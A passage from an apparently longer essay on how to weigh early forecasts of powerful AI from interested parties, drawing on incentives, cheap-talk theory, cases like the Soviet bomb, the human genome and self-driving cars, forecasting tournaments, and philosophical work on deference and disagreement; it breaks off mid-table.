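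Late forecasts are selected in the same way. The latest of the ten forecasts would typically be about 25 years, and a television producer who wanted a lively debate might well invite the parties with the earliest and latest forecasts. Viewers would hear forecasts of 4 and 25 years and conclude that the field was deeply divided, even though all ten parties were equally skilled and unbiased.

### What does the party gain from an early date?

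An early date can be worth a lot of money to the party predicting it. Investors who require a return of 15% a year would pay about 66 cents today for a dollar due in three years, but only 12 cents for a dollar due in fifteen. The same machine is worth over five times as much to them if it arrives in three years, as the informed party predicts, rather than in fifteen, as the outside forecaster does. A believable early date can raise a publicly traded company's share price in the same way, which matters to Anthropic too now that it has filed to sell shares.

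Early dates also help with recruitment, because many engineers would like to be present when the machine first works. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) set Mark Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "now in sight" beside the pay packages of up to $300 million he was reportedly using to attract researchers to Meta. A date can also influence policy. Anthropic's submission to the White House predicted powerful AI within the current administration, which gave officials a reason to act on its recommendations themselves instead of leaving them to their successors.

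Narayanan and colleagues think these interests are a much stronger reason to distrust insiders than any reason to trust them. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known supporters of training ever larger models, who had reason to promote that approach while OpenAI was raising money for it. He began saying that the age of scaling was over after he founded Safe Superintelligence, which has far less money than its rivals and must convince investors that it can still compete. They say only that this is "perhaps" why he changed his position. He could equally have changed his mind for the reasons he gave, since the news about the larger models was out by then.

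Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener can't check it. When speaker and listener want the same thing, cheap talk can be perfectly informative, as when two people agree where to meet. But suppose a company always wants investors to believe in a date half as far away as the one it expects. If it halves its forecast, investors will learn to double whatever it says, and the company will then have a reason to quarter its forecast instead. No exact code can last, but a vaguer message such as "soon" or "not soon" can, provided that a company with nothing close to ready would rather not say "soon". Even then, the message may be weak evidence. If the maker would announce "within five years" 90% of the time when that was true and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The forecaster's probability that the technology will arrive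 within five years should then rise from 14% to about 20%. The leased factory raised it to 33%, because a maker pays for a lease and would be less likely to sign one with nothing to build.

Companies can have these incentives without anybody lying. Founders who sincerely expect the machine in three years find it easier to raise money than those who expect it in fifteen, so more of them stay in business long enough for reporters to interview them. Buehler and colleagues similarly stressed that the planning fallacy doesn't depend on deceit, although promoters of large public works may deliberately understate the cost and time to get political approval.

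### Reasons not to discount the early date too heavily

People can also have incentives to predict late dates. A company that names a year and misses it loses credibility with investors, and one that sells current products may not want customers to wait for much better ones. Anyone hoping to avoid regulation has a reason to say that dangerous AI is decades away. Academics who have seen AI funding collapse after earlier waves of hype have a reason to sound cautious. A forecaster who discounts Anthropic's date because of its commercial interests should examine the skeptics' interests as carefully, though the skeptics usually have much less money at stake.

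Outsiders can also predict too late a date for other reasons. The observers in the assignment experiment did, and AI Impacts expects people who chose not to go into AI to be somewhat too pessimistic about it, just as those who went in are too optimistic. AI skeptics have already moved their forecasts much earlier. *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025) reports that forecasts of human-level AI within two decades once seemed speculative, but that by 2025 both the industry's leaders and its traditional skeptics were giving dates between three and twenty years away.

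If the skeptics' old dates had been unbiased, they should have moved later about as often as earlier. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the old dates were too late. It isn't proof, because a single surprise, the success of large language models, could have caused all the revisions. Some skeptics may also have shortened their timelines because the companies shortened theirs, in which case their agreement with the companies is not fully independent evidence.

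A motive to exaggerate makes a party's announcement weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. It also doesn't weaken any facts and arguments published with the announcement, because the outside forecaster can check those. Commercial motives can't explain every early date either. Kokotajlo no longer works for an AI company and has timelines about as short as theirs, although he could still be a natural optimist.

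Adjusting a forecast for the forecaster's supposed motives is also risky, because anyone can think of a motive for a forecast they dislike. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten had repeatedly found that doing this, instead of looking at people's statements and track record, was easy to justify and actively misleading, though that is one person's experience.

The outside forecaster can also count the same bias several times. He might multiply the informed party's three years by 1.6 for the planning fallacy, by 2 for the optimism of people who enter the field and by 2.5 because he has heard from the earliest of ten parties. The result is 24 years, nine years later than his own median. The party's early date would then have moved his forecast later, which makes sense only if the party is more likely to say "three years" when the machine is far off. The corrections overlap, since natural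 optimists are also likely to make optimistic plans and to give the earliest date. A single correction based on how such parties' past forecasts turned out is safer.

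## How have early dates from well-informed parties turned out?

To work out such a correction, a forecaster needs past cases in which someone with inside knowledge predicted an early date, someone else predicted a much later one, and the outcome is now known. The Soviet atomic bomb, the sequencing of the human genome and the self-driving car are among the best documented. The early date was right for the bomb and mostly wrong for the car. Whether it was right for the genome depends on what counts as a finished sequence.

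### The Soviet atomic bomb

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the newspaper dispatch *Knowledge of Bomb Can Be Acquired in Five Years* reported Sir James Chadwick's view that any nation with reasonable industry and access to the materials could build an atomic bomb within five years. Chadwick led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, told Congress the Soviet Union would need twenty years. At a public meeting in December 1945, Groves said that the bomb was a problem for our grandchildren. When told that nearly all the scientists who had worked on the bomb disagreed, he replied that they didn't understand the problem.

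The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after Chadwick spoke.

Groves knew more than almost anybody about the industrial effort behind a bomb, and this misled him. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves asked American industrialists what the Soviets could manage. A senior official at DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, said the Soviets would not live long enough to build one like it. On June 1, 1945, other executives gave estimates to the committee planning postwar nuclear policy. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming they already had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse estimated at least three years for an electromagnetic plant if they had German help, and a vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten for a gas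 diffusion plant. The committee concluded that America had a lead of three to ten years in production facilities, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office.

The Soviets needed only one of these plants to get a bomb. Their first bomb used plutonium, so the relevant estimate was the DuPont president's, which was about right. The ten-year estimate was for a process they didn't need at first. But Groves became more confident in his twenty-year estimate with each executive he heard. In June 1948 he wrote in a magazine that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in under a decade even if America had sent them complete blueprints in 1945. The Soviets tested one fourteen months later. Houghton calls the mistake mirror-imaging, meaning that Groves assumed the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had.

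The Central Intelligence Agency's forecasters were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project, and they had secret reports. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecast. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated both dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, so the forecast had become more precise but less accurate over nearly three years of work.

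The analysts relied mainly on estimates of uranium ore. America and Britain controlled most of the rich ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1% or 2% uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested the Soviets didn't have enough ore for a large program. Then an engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. The factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Steury thinks nobody could have had a non-nuclear use for that much calcium.

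The agency's analysts worked out that the calcium was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors. They dismissed these findings because the known ore could not support a program of that size. The Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals that the analysts didn't know about. In terms of the leased-factory example, the calcium had a very high likelihood ratio, but the analysts treated their estimate of the ore as almost certain, so the new evidence hardly changed their view.

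Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* recounts that after the test, the agency's director claimed an error of only a "few months". He was presumably counting from mid-1950. The test came ten months before then and almost four years before the date considered most probable.

The agency's range was also too narrow. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, its July 1948 memorandum to the president, gives mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible". Suppose this meant a 5% chance by then, and the median was mid-1953. A lognormal distribution through those two points gives only about a 0.4% chance that the Soviets would have a bomb by the day they tested it. With the same median but a log standard deviation of 1, like the outside forecaster's in the running example, the chance would have been about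 7%.

Chadwick, Groves and the agency were each well informed about different things, so this case doesn't show that the better-informed party was right. Being a scientist didn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Marginal Revolution reports that many scientists expected a Soviet bomb in 1952 and some expected it in 1970. None of these forecasters were working on the Soviet bomb, and the Soviet scientists who were building it weren't announcing dates.

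### The human genome

In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced that they would form a company to sequence the human genome in three years. The American government's $3 billion program aimed to finish by 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perkin-Elmer in Project to Map DNA*. Unlike anyone in the bomb case, Venter was forecasting his own work. He had access to Perkin-Elmer's new, faster sequencing machines. His method also differed from the public project's, in that he planned to break up the whole genome, sequence the fragments and have computers reassemble them. Smaglik's *Privatizing the Human Genome?* credited the machines and the method with making a 2001 target feasible, at a cost of $150 million to $300 million.

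Smaglik reports in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* that scientists on the public project replied that Venter's method, if it worked at all, would produce a rough draft with many holes. Within months, the project's leaders had announced their own draft for the end of 2001 and moved the date for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003. In February 1999, when they had sequenced less than 15% of the genome, they moved the date for the draft up to the spring of 2000.

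Francis Collins, who led the American project, explains that last date in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001). He estimated that the five largest centers could soon make up to 36 million readings a year, of which about 75% would succeed. At about 500 letters of DNA per reading, that comes to 13.5 billion letters a year, enough to cover the genome's roughly 3 billion letters 4.5 times. A good draft needs to cover them four or five times. The new machines worked poorly at first, and by September 1999 the centers were well behind. But by January 2000 they were sequencing 1,000 letters a second, and on June 26 they and Venter's company, Celera, announced their drafts together at the White House. Both groups published in February 2001. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, the public project declared its goals met on April 14, 2003, more than two years before the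 date it had originally given Congress.

Whether Venter met his date depends on what he had promised. Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998) described the plan as sequencing "a large portion" of the genome, which Celera had published within 33 months. The Los Angeles Times described the goal as "completing the sequencing", but Celera's paper covered only the euchromatic portion, which contains most of the genes. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) recalls a more ambitious claim, that Celera had sequenced the genome faster, more cheaply and more completely than the public project. Sulston led the British center and was a rival of Venter's, so he had a motive to hold Celera to the stricter version.

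The public project's "complete" sequence also had gaps. Its leaders had expected to leave out some highly repetitive regions. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) reports that several committee members worried that, without a clearer definition, somebody could simply declare the genome finished when the date came. Researchers did not publish an essentially gap-free sequence until 2022, so by that standard both 2001 and 2005 were far too early.

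#### Did Venter's claim bring the date forward?

Venter may have helped his own prediction come true, because the public project changed its plans soon after his announcement. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* says the project responded to Celera by asking for more money and giving priority to a rough draft. Collins admitted in 1998 that the private plans had had a "crystallizing effect", but said the project would have kept its faster schedule even if Celera had dropped out. In 2001 he accepted that the competition had been an extra incentive, but insisted that most of the technical advances came from earlier work on the public project.

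Collins had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had some support. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the project, reports that two of the project's leading scientists already believed in the mid-1990s that they could finish before 2005 by gradually improving existing methods. The best guess is that Venter sped up the draft by a year or more and the finished sequence by less.

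An outside forecaster should therefore consider how an announcement will affect the work, as well as what evidence it provides. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical machine announces "three years" purely to impress investors, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If rivals believe it and double the pace of the work, the forecaster's median should still fall from 15 years to about 7.5, and his probability for the next five years should rise from 14% to about 34%. The doubling is a made-up figure, and probably high. An early date could also delay the machine if it alarmed people who were able to stop the work.

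### Self-driving cars

In September 2012, at the signing of a California law on self-driving cars, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience the cars within five years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his elder son would be old enough for a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy didn't need one. Urmson's statement was more of a goal than a forecast, but he probably knew more about the cars than anyone else.

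Google's project became Waymo. In April 2017 it invited the public in Phoenix to ride in its cars with an employee at the wheel, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless service there. Brin was right if a ride with a safety driver counts; otherwise he was about three years too early. In late 2026, people can call a driverless Waymo taxi in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other American cities, but only for trips within the areas Waymo has chosen. Most of the world still relies on human drivers.

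Elon Musk's dates for self-driving Teslas turned out much worse. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the trip did not happen by then. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides began in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

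Both companies had far more data about their cars than any outsider. They could see how well the cars drove on ordinary roads, but not how many rare situations remained or how long each would take to solve. Narayanan's point about products that have to fail in real conditions before anyone can improve them applies here. Competition may have helped the genome draft meet its early date, but it didn't do the same for self-driving cars, which many well-funded companies were racing to build by the late 2010s.

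| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chadwick, 1945: a bomb for any industrial nation with the materials | 5 years | 4 years | 0.8 |
| Groves, about 1945: the Soviet bomb | 20 years | 4 years | 0.2 |
| CIA, July 1948: the Soviet bomb | 5 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 |
| Venter, 1998: the genome | 3 years | 2.1 years (draft announced) or 4.9 years (public project finished) | 0.7 or 1.6 |
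| Public project, as of May 1998: the genome | 7.6 years | 4.9 years | 0.6 |
| Brin, 2012: rides for ordinary people | 5 years | 4.6 years (safety driver) or 8 years (no driver) | 0.9 or 1.6 |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | up to 1.7 years | over 6 years for the first paid rides | over 3.6 |

Multiplying the time each informed party predicted by 1.6, the correction that fits the thesis students, would have worked well for the stricter versions of Venter's and Brin's forecasts. It would have made the forecasts for the bomb less accurate, and Musk's would still have been much too early.

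### Did AI experts do better than anybody else?

A larger collection of forecasts should be more reliable than a few famous cases. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. The paper found that experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, that about a third of them put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and that non-experts' predictions looked almost the same, and it concluded that experts had added nothing.

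The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed. The database had no column recording who was an expert. The column that the authors had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error, and Armstrong supplied new figures that sorted the predictions by who had made them:

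| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do seem to differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The figures don't show which group was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived and nobody could score the later dates. This paper doesn't support the original claim, which people still repeat, that AI experts predict no better than anyone else.

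The error didn't affect the wide disagreement among the predictions. If predictions for one event differ by up to a century, most of them must be badly wrong. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the median of many poor guesses can still be useful.

Armstrong and Sotala also found 15 predictions that had already failed, and noted that these had predicted much the same waiting times as the rest. The success rate of zero out of 15 was inevitable, because until human-level AI exists, every date that has passed is a failure and every other date is unresolved. All 15 were also about the same event, so they are closer to one observation than to 15. If the machine in the running example took fifteen years, every forecast of under fifteen years would fail before any forecast could succeed.

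Published predictions may not have been typical of researchers' views either. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed many more people than had published predictions by then. Most of those he surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database counted his whole survey as one prediction. Because the boldest forecasts attract the most attention, someone who read only the published dates would have thought the field was more optimistic than it was.

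### A tournament with scores

The best evidence about AI forecasts comes from forecasters who gave probabilities on questions with clear answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions whose answers became known.

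AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups had also put low probabilities on the scores that language models went on to achieve in three standard tests:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
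| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts were less wrong about all four outcomes. Rapid progress in language models was behind all four, so the outcomes weren't independent. Treating them as one surprise gives a likelihood ratio of between about 2 and 4 in favor of the experts. Multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, as if the outcomes were independent, gives about 65. The right ratio is somewhere between these figures, probably nearer the lower end.

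On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was 0.60 million tons, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tons.

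In all of these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, where progress was faster than either group expected, and less accurate on climate technology (hydrogen and carbon removal), where it was slower. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Looking at only one of these fields would therefore have given a misleading idea of how much to trust the experts' early dates.

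Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

These questions covered only about three years, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts fifteen years ahead. The institute also found no meaningful link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the risks to humanity by 2100, so short-run accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-run views to trust.

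In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought were very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel assess the list after 2000. The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright linked this to sustained improvements in the underlying technologies, such as computer chips. Kahn and Wiener were well-read generalists who weren't building any of these technologies, so the result is better evidence about early dates in general than about predictions based on inside knowledge.

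### Why there is no usable success rate

The evidence above isn't good enough to show how often informed parties' early dates come true, mainly because of how people choose the cases. These cases therefore can't serve as a reference class, which would mean taking a rate from them, say 40%, and applying it to every later case.

People remember Groves's forecast and Musk's million robotaxis because both were badly wrong. There must be many companies that promised a new machine in three years and quietly gave up after five, but they are unlikely to appear in anyone's list. Hindsight also makes successful forecasters look wiser than they were. American estimates for the first Soviet atomic bomb ran from the late 1940s to 1970, so somebody was almost bound to be right. Marginal Revolution credits the Air Force with being the one institution that got the date right, but few people could have known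 in 1946 that it would be.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the definition used, as it does for Venter and Brin. More recently, the result of Amodei's prediction about AI-written code depends partly on whose code one counts. Someone could make insiders look reliable by choosing the generous definition each time, or unreliable by choosing the strict one, without getting a fact wrong.

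There are also only three cases. Suppose the early date was right for the bomb and the genome and wrong for the car, and the forecaster starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. His best estimate of the success rate is then 60%, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 25% and 90%. If he counts the genome date as wrong under the strict definition, the estimate falls to 40% and the range to between about 10% and 75%. Both ranges assume that the three cases are a random sample of early forecasts, which they certainly aren't.

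More cases would help only if they were similar enough to the present one. The forecaster could compare the hypothetical machine with secret weapons programs, large scientific projects or consumer products, and would get a different success rate from each. Any of these comparisons is defensible for powerful AI. The existing cases are more useful as a warning against extreme confidence. The bomb and the Olympiad gold medal are reasons to give an informed party's early date more than a negligible chance, and the robotaxis are a reason not to treat it as nearly certain.

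### What did the successful early forecasts have in common?

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish projects that need mainly "grind", meaning a lot of money and labor on a known method, from projects that need new insights. People can estimate grind fairly well, but they have little basis for predicting when somebody will have an idea. This distinction may explain more about how early dates have turned out than the amount of inside knowledge does.

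By this test, Venter's early date deserved some credit. People had already sequenced smaller genomes, and they knew the speed of the machines and the length of the human genome, so Collins could work out his own date for the draft by multiplication. Chadwick's forecast was similar in that the Americans had already shown that a bomb would work. Steury calls that certainty an "incalculable advantage" for the Soviets. With self-driving cars, engineers knew how to make a car drive itself in good conditions, but they couldn't tell how many problems remained.

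Groves is a counterexample. He counted the work in great detail, down to the 12,000 construction drawings for a single plant, and was still wrong by a factor of five. He counted what the Americans had done, including work the Soviets could skip, copy or steal. An estimate of the remaining work helps only if it covers the quickest route anyone might take.

Three cases are too few to show that countable work made the difference. The car, the one miss, was also the only one of the three that was a product for private customers, had to share the road with the public and came after 2000. Any of these differences could explain the results equally well. The broader studies give some independent support for the role of countable work. Albright's panel found the most successes where there was a steady trend to extend, and in the tournament a simple extension of the trend did at least as well as the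 typical individual. Armstrong and Sotala also cite research in which experts performed best on repetitive tasks that they could divide into parts, with quick feedback on their mistakes. Building a new technology for the first time provides little of that feedback.

The outside forecaster could therefore ask the maker of the hypothetical machine how much work remains, how fast its engineers are completing that work now, and whether every step uses a method that has already worked somewhere. If the answers resemble Collins's calculation, the three-year date deserves more weight than the maker's reputation alone would justify. For powerful AI, the companies can show how fast their systems have improved on many tests, but there is no agreed measure of how much further the systems have to go.

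## Should one adopt the better-informed forecast or treat it as evidence?

The past cases don't give the outside forecaster a success rate to apply to the informed party's three-year forecast, so he needs another way to use it. He could defer, adopting the party's probability as his own because of who holds it. His probability of a machine within three years would then rise from 5.4% (rounded to 5% in the earlier table) to 50%. Or he could treat the party's claim as evidence, like the leased factory, and ask how likely the party would have been to make it if the machine were still a long way off. Complete deference suits only a few unusual cases. Treating the claim as evidence works more generally, but the resulting probability can be anywhere from barely above 5% to higher than the party's own 50%.

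### When copying a forecast makes sense

Most people defer completely to somebody about something. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of his local weather forecaster. If her probability of rain is 60%, so is his. In general, a person who defers completely to an expert about an event A follows this rule for every value of x:

> P(A, given that the expert's probability for A is x) = x

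The philosopher Elga points out that adopting a better-informed party's probability means deferring to both their information and their judgment. They must know everything relevant that the forecaster knows, and they must draw the right conclusions from it. If the forecaster learns their probability from a public announcement, they must also be saying what they really think. These conditions rule out someone who has all the data but is drunk, or who has a reason to mislead.

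*On Individual Risk* (2014) describes an ideal case in which the expert started with the same probabilities as the listener and has since observed more. The listener should then adopt her probability, because learning it is as good as learning everything she has observed. It also follows that, before he hears it, his own probability must equal the average of the probabilities he thinks she might give, so merely knowing that an expert exists is no reason to change his forecast.

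The outside forecaster can check whether deferring would be consistent by averaging the forecasts he expected the party to announce, weighted by how likely he thought each one was. Suppose he expected the party to announce either a 50% chance within three years or a 2% chance. The average matches his own forecast of 5.4% only if he thought it about 7% likely that the party would say 50%. If he would have guessed beforehand that a company raising money would probably say something like 50%, he can't consistently adopt that number when he hears it.

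An adviser with good judgment may still lack something the listener knows. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that a weather forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should ask what probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. The outside forecaster is in a similar position if he knows that comparable projects ran late and the party, like nearly all the students in the assignment experiment, hasn't thought about them. He would need the forecast the party would make with that record in mind, which it may never have made.

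Almost no one deserves to be believed no matter what they say. Elga would conclude that his forecaster was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow. Still, some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, hold that laypeople should set aside their own judgment and believe whatever the experts say, a view Worsnip describes in *Deference to Experts*. An ideal reasoner might give his own assessment a little weight, but real people tend to give theirs too much, so they might get closer to the truth by always deferring.

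Worsnip finds adopting the experts' view most plausible where nearly all of them agree, or where the layperson isn't competent to assess the evidence at all. Neither condition fits powerful AI well, since the experts' dates are decades apart and an educated outsider can follow much of the evidence. When experts are split, Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgment. A forecaster who has to plan still needs probabilities, but he could treat the split as a reason to keep his range of dates wide.

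### More information or better judgment?

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes deferring to a "database expert", who has more information, from deferring to an "analyst expert", who is better at working out what the information implies. An outsider could catch up with a database expert by reading the same files, but an analyst expert would still get more out of them than the outsider would.

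The informed party clearly knows more about its own laboratory, but that doesn't make it better at judging how long the remaining work will take. The CIA's analysts had the secret report about the calcium and still misjudged the Soviet program. In AI, if insiders are only a few months ahead of well-connected outsiders, someone who adopts a company's date is deferring mainly to its judgment. The evidence about that judgment is mixed. In the forecasting tournament, the subject experts beat the superforecasters on AI but lost to them on climate technology.

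Complete deference also leads to a contradiction if the expert is unsure of its own expertise. Suppose the outside forecaster resolves to adopt every opinion of whichever company is the best judge of the technology, and the informed party is 80% sure that it is that company. If he assumes that the party is the best judge, he must be certain that it is, but he must also be only 80% sure, because he has adopted its opinions. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that the standard principles of deference fail for modest experts like this. They propose a weaker kind of trust, which amounts to being willing to let the expert make one's decisions. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) restates one of their main results, that a person trusts an expert on a question in this sense exactly when he expects the expert to be at least as accurate on it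 as he is.

Trusting someone in this way doesn't require adopting their probability. *Local Trust* describes an adviser, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident when she says 75%. Someone who hasn't yet heard her probability would still do better to let her decide for him than to decide himself, whatever the stakes. But if he then hears her say 75%, his own probability should be different.

The outside forecaster can't fairly judge the party's accuracy by assuming that his own unrevised forecast is right. If the chance really is 5.4%, as he estimated, his forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.05, against 0.25 for the party's 50%. Almost anyone who disagreed with him would look less accurate by that test. He has to ask which of them he would have expected to be more accurate before he learned that they disagreed.

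### Disagreement about the same evidence

Elga makes the same point with a horse race. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch the finish. One is confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. Elga thinks each should give their own verdict a 50% chance of being right. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right, that friend could reasonably be 70% sure in every later disagreement too. After a long series of races, that friend would be almost certain of being the better judge without ever learning a result, which is absurd.

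The argument also applies to advisers who are better than oneself. If the outside forecaster expected beforehand that the party would be right in 70% of their disagreements, an actual disagreement is no reason to lower that figure. General Groves did roughly the opposite when he dismissed the scientists who disagreed with his date for the Soviet bomb.

A very strange answer can count against the person who gives it. Elga borrows an example in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. The first is right to suspect the second, because anyone would have agreed beforehand that an answer they find insane is usually wrong. This reasoning is less useful for technology forecasts, where a sense of what is absurd may be unreliable. Someone who was as surprised as the superforecasters were by AI's Olympiad gold medal has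 less reason to dismiss the next early date on instinct.

The horse race is also unusually simple because a view about one race isn't tied to views about anything else. Elga contrasts it with two friends who disagree about abortion. Each thinks the other is wrong about souls, rights and much else, so neither regards the other as an equal on the subject. Once they set all those questions aside, they have no common ground for judging each other. Arguments about when powerful AI will arrive are somewhere in between. A skeptic may think Anthropic's staff are also wrong about scaling laws and what the tests measure, but some of those disagreements produce predictions that people can score within a year or two, which gives the two sides some common ground.

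#### The case for standing firm

Some philosophers think people can reasonably hold on to a view that an equal rejects. Thomas Kelly, whom Elga quotes, argues that whether they can depends on who has in fact judged the evidence correctly. Suppose the published evidence supports fifteen years, and the party says three because it forgot to allow time for building a test plant. The outside forecaster read the evidence correctly, so it seems odd that the party's mistake should make him less confident.

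Elga replies that merely comparing the two answers doesn't show which side made the mistake, even if one side did much better. This is convincing if the outside forecaster has seen only the party's date, but less so if he has read the party's reasoning and found that it leaves out the test plant. He should then ask the party about the omission. If it has no answer, he has a good reason, independent of his own median, to discount the party's date.

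Standing firm can also help others. Worsnip mentions an argument, dating back to John Stuart Mill, that a society is more likely to find the truth if some people are willing to challenge the accepted view. A forecaster who always adopts the best-informed party's number will never find that party's mistakes. This is a good reason for forecasters to keep publishing their own arguments, but not to bet as if nobody had disagreed.

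### Why can't they just agree?

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose that the outside forecaster's 5% and the informed party's 50% were common knowledge, and consider every situation consistent with that knowledge. In each one, the forecaster's evidence leads him to 5%, so under the shared prior the machine arrives on time in 5% of them overall. But in each one the informed party's evidence leads it to 50%, so the machine must also arrive on time in 50% of them, which is a contradiction.

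Neither condition holds here. The party's founders were probably more optimistic about the machine than the outside forecaster before either side had any evidence, which may be why they founded the company. Valsecchi (2018) notes in *Learning from Experts* that economic models of expert advice usually assume that both sides start with the same views and agree on how likely each observation would be in each possible state of the world. The outside forecaster and the party may well also disagree about what a successful laboratory test implies. Their probabilities aren't common knowledge either. The forecaster has read the party's announcement, but the party has probably never heard of him and so hasn't taken his 5% into account.

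Even if the conditions held, the forecaster wouldn't necessarily end up at the better-informed party's number. Suppose two engineers both start at 50%, and each privately sees a different successful test with a likelihood ratio of 4, so both move to 80%. When they compare notes, the ratios multiply to 16 and both move to 94%, whereas copying or averaging each other's forecasts would have left them at 80%.

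### The claim as a piece of evidence

In the 1970s and 1980s, several statisticians and decision theorists worked out how to use an expert's opinion without adopting it. Valsecchi's survey describes Peter Morris's idea that consulting an expert is like performing an experiment: the listener doesn't know beforehand what the expert will say, so her answer gives him new data. Christian Genest and Mark Schervish developed this approach. The expert's probability sums up what she knows, but the listener treats it as evidence. He has to judge how likely she was to give that probability if the event was going to happen, and how likely she was to give it if it wasn't.

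For the hypothetical machine, the outside forecaster needs three numbers. The first is his prior probability that it will arrive within three years, which is 5.4%. The second is the chance that the party would make its claim if the machine were that close, which he estimates at 80%. The third is the chance that the party would make the same claim if the machine were more than three years away. This can be called the false-alarm rate, although the party gave only a 50% chance, so a later arrival would not by itself show that the party was wrong.

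The table shows outcomes for 1,000 situations like this one at three false-alarm rates. The machine arrives within three years in 54 of the situations, and the party makes the claim in 43 of those.

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Claims when the machine is close | Claims when it isn't | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 43 of 54 | 568 of 946 | 43 out of 611, or 7% |
| 20% | 4 | 43 of 54 | 189 of 946 | 43 out of 232, or 19% |
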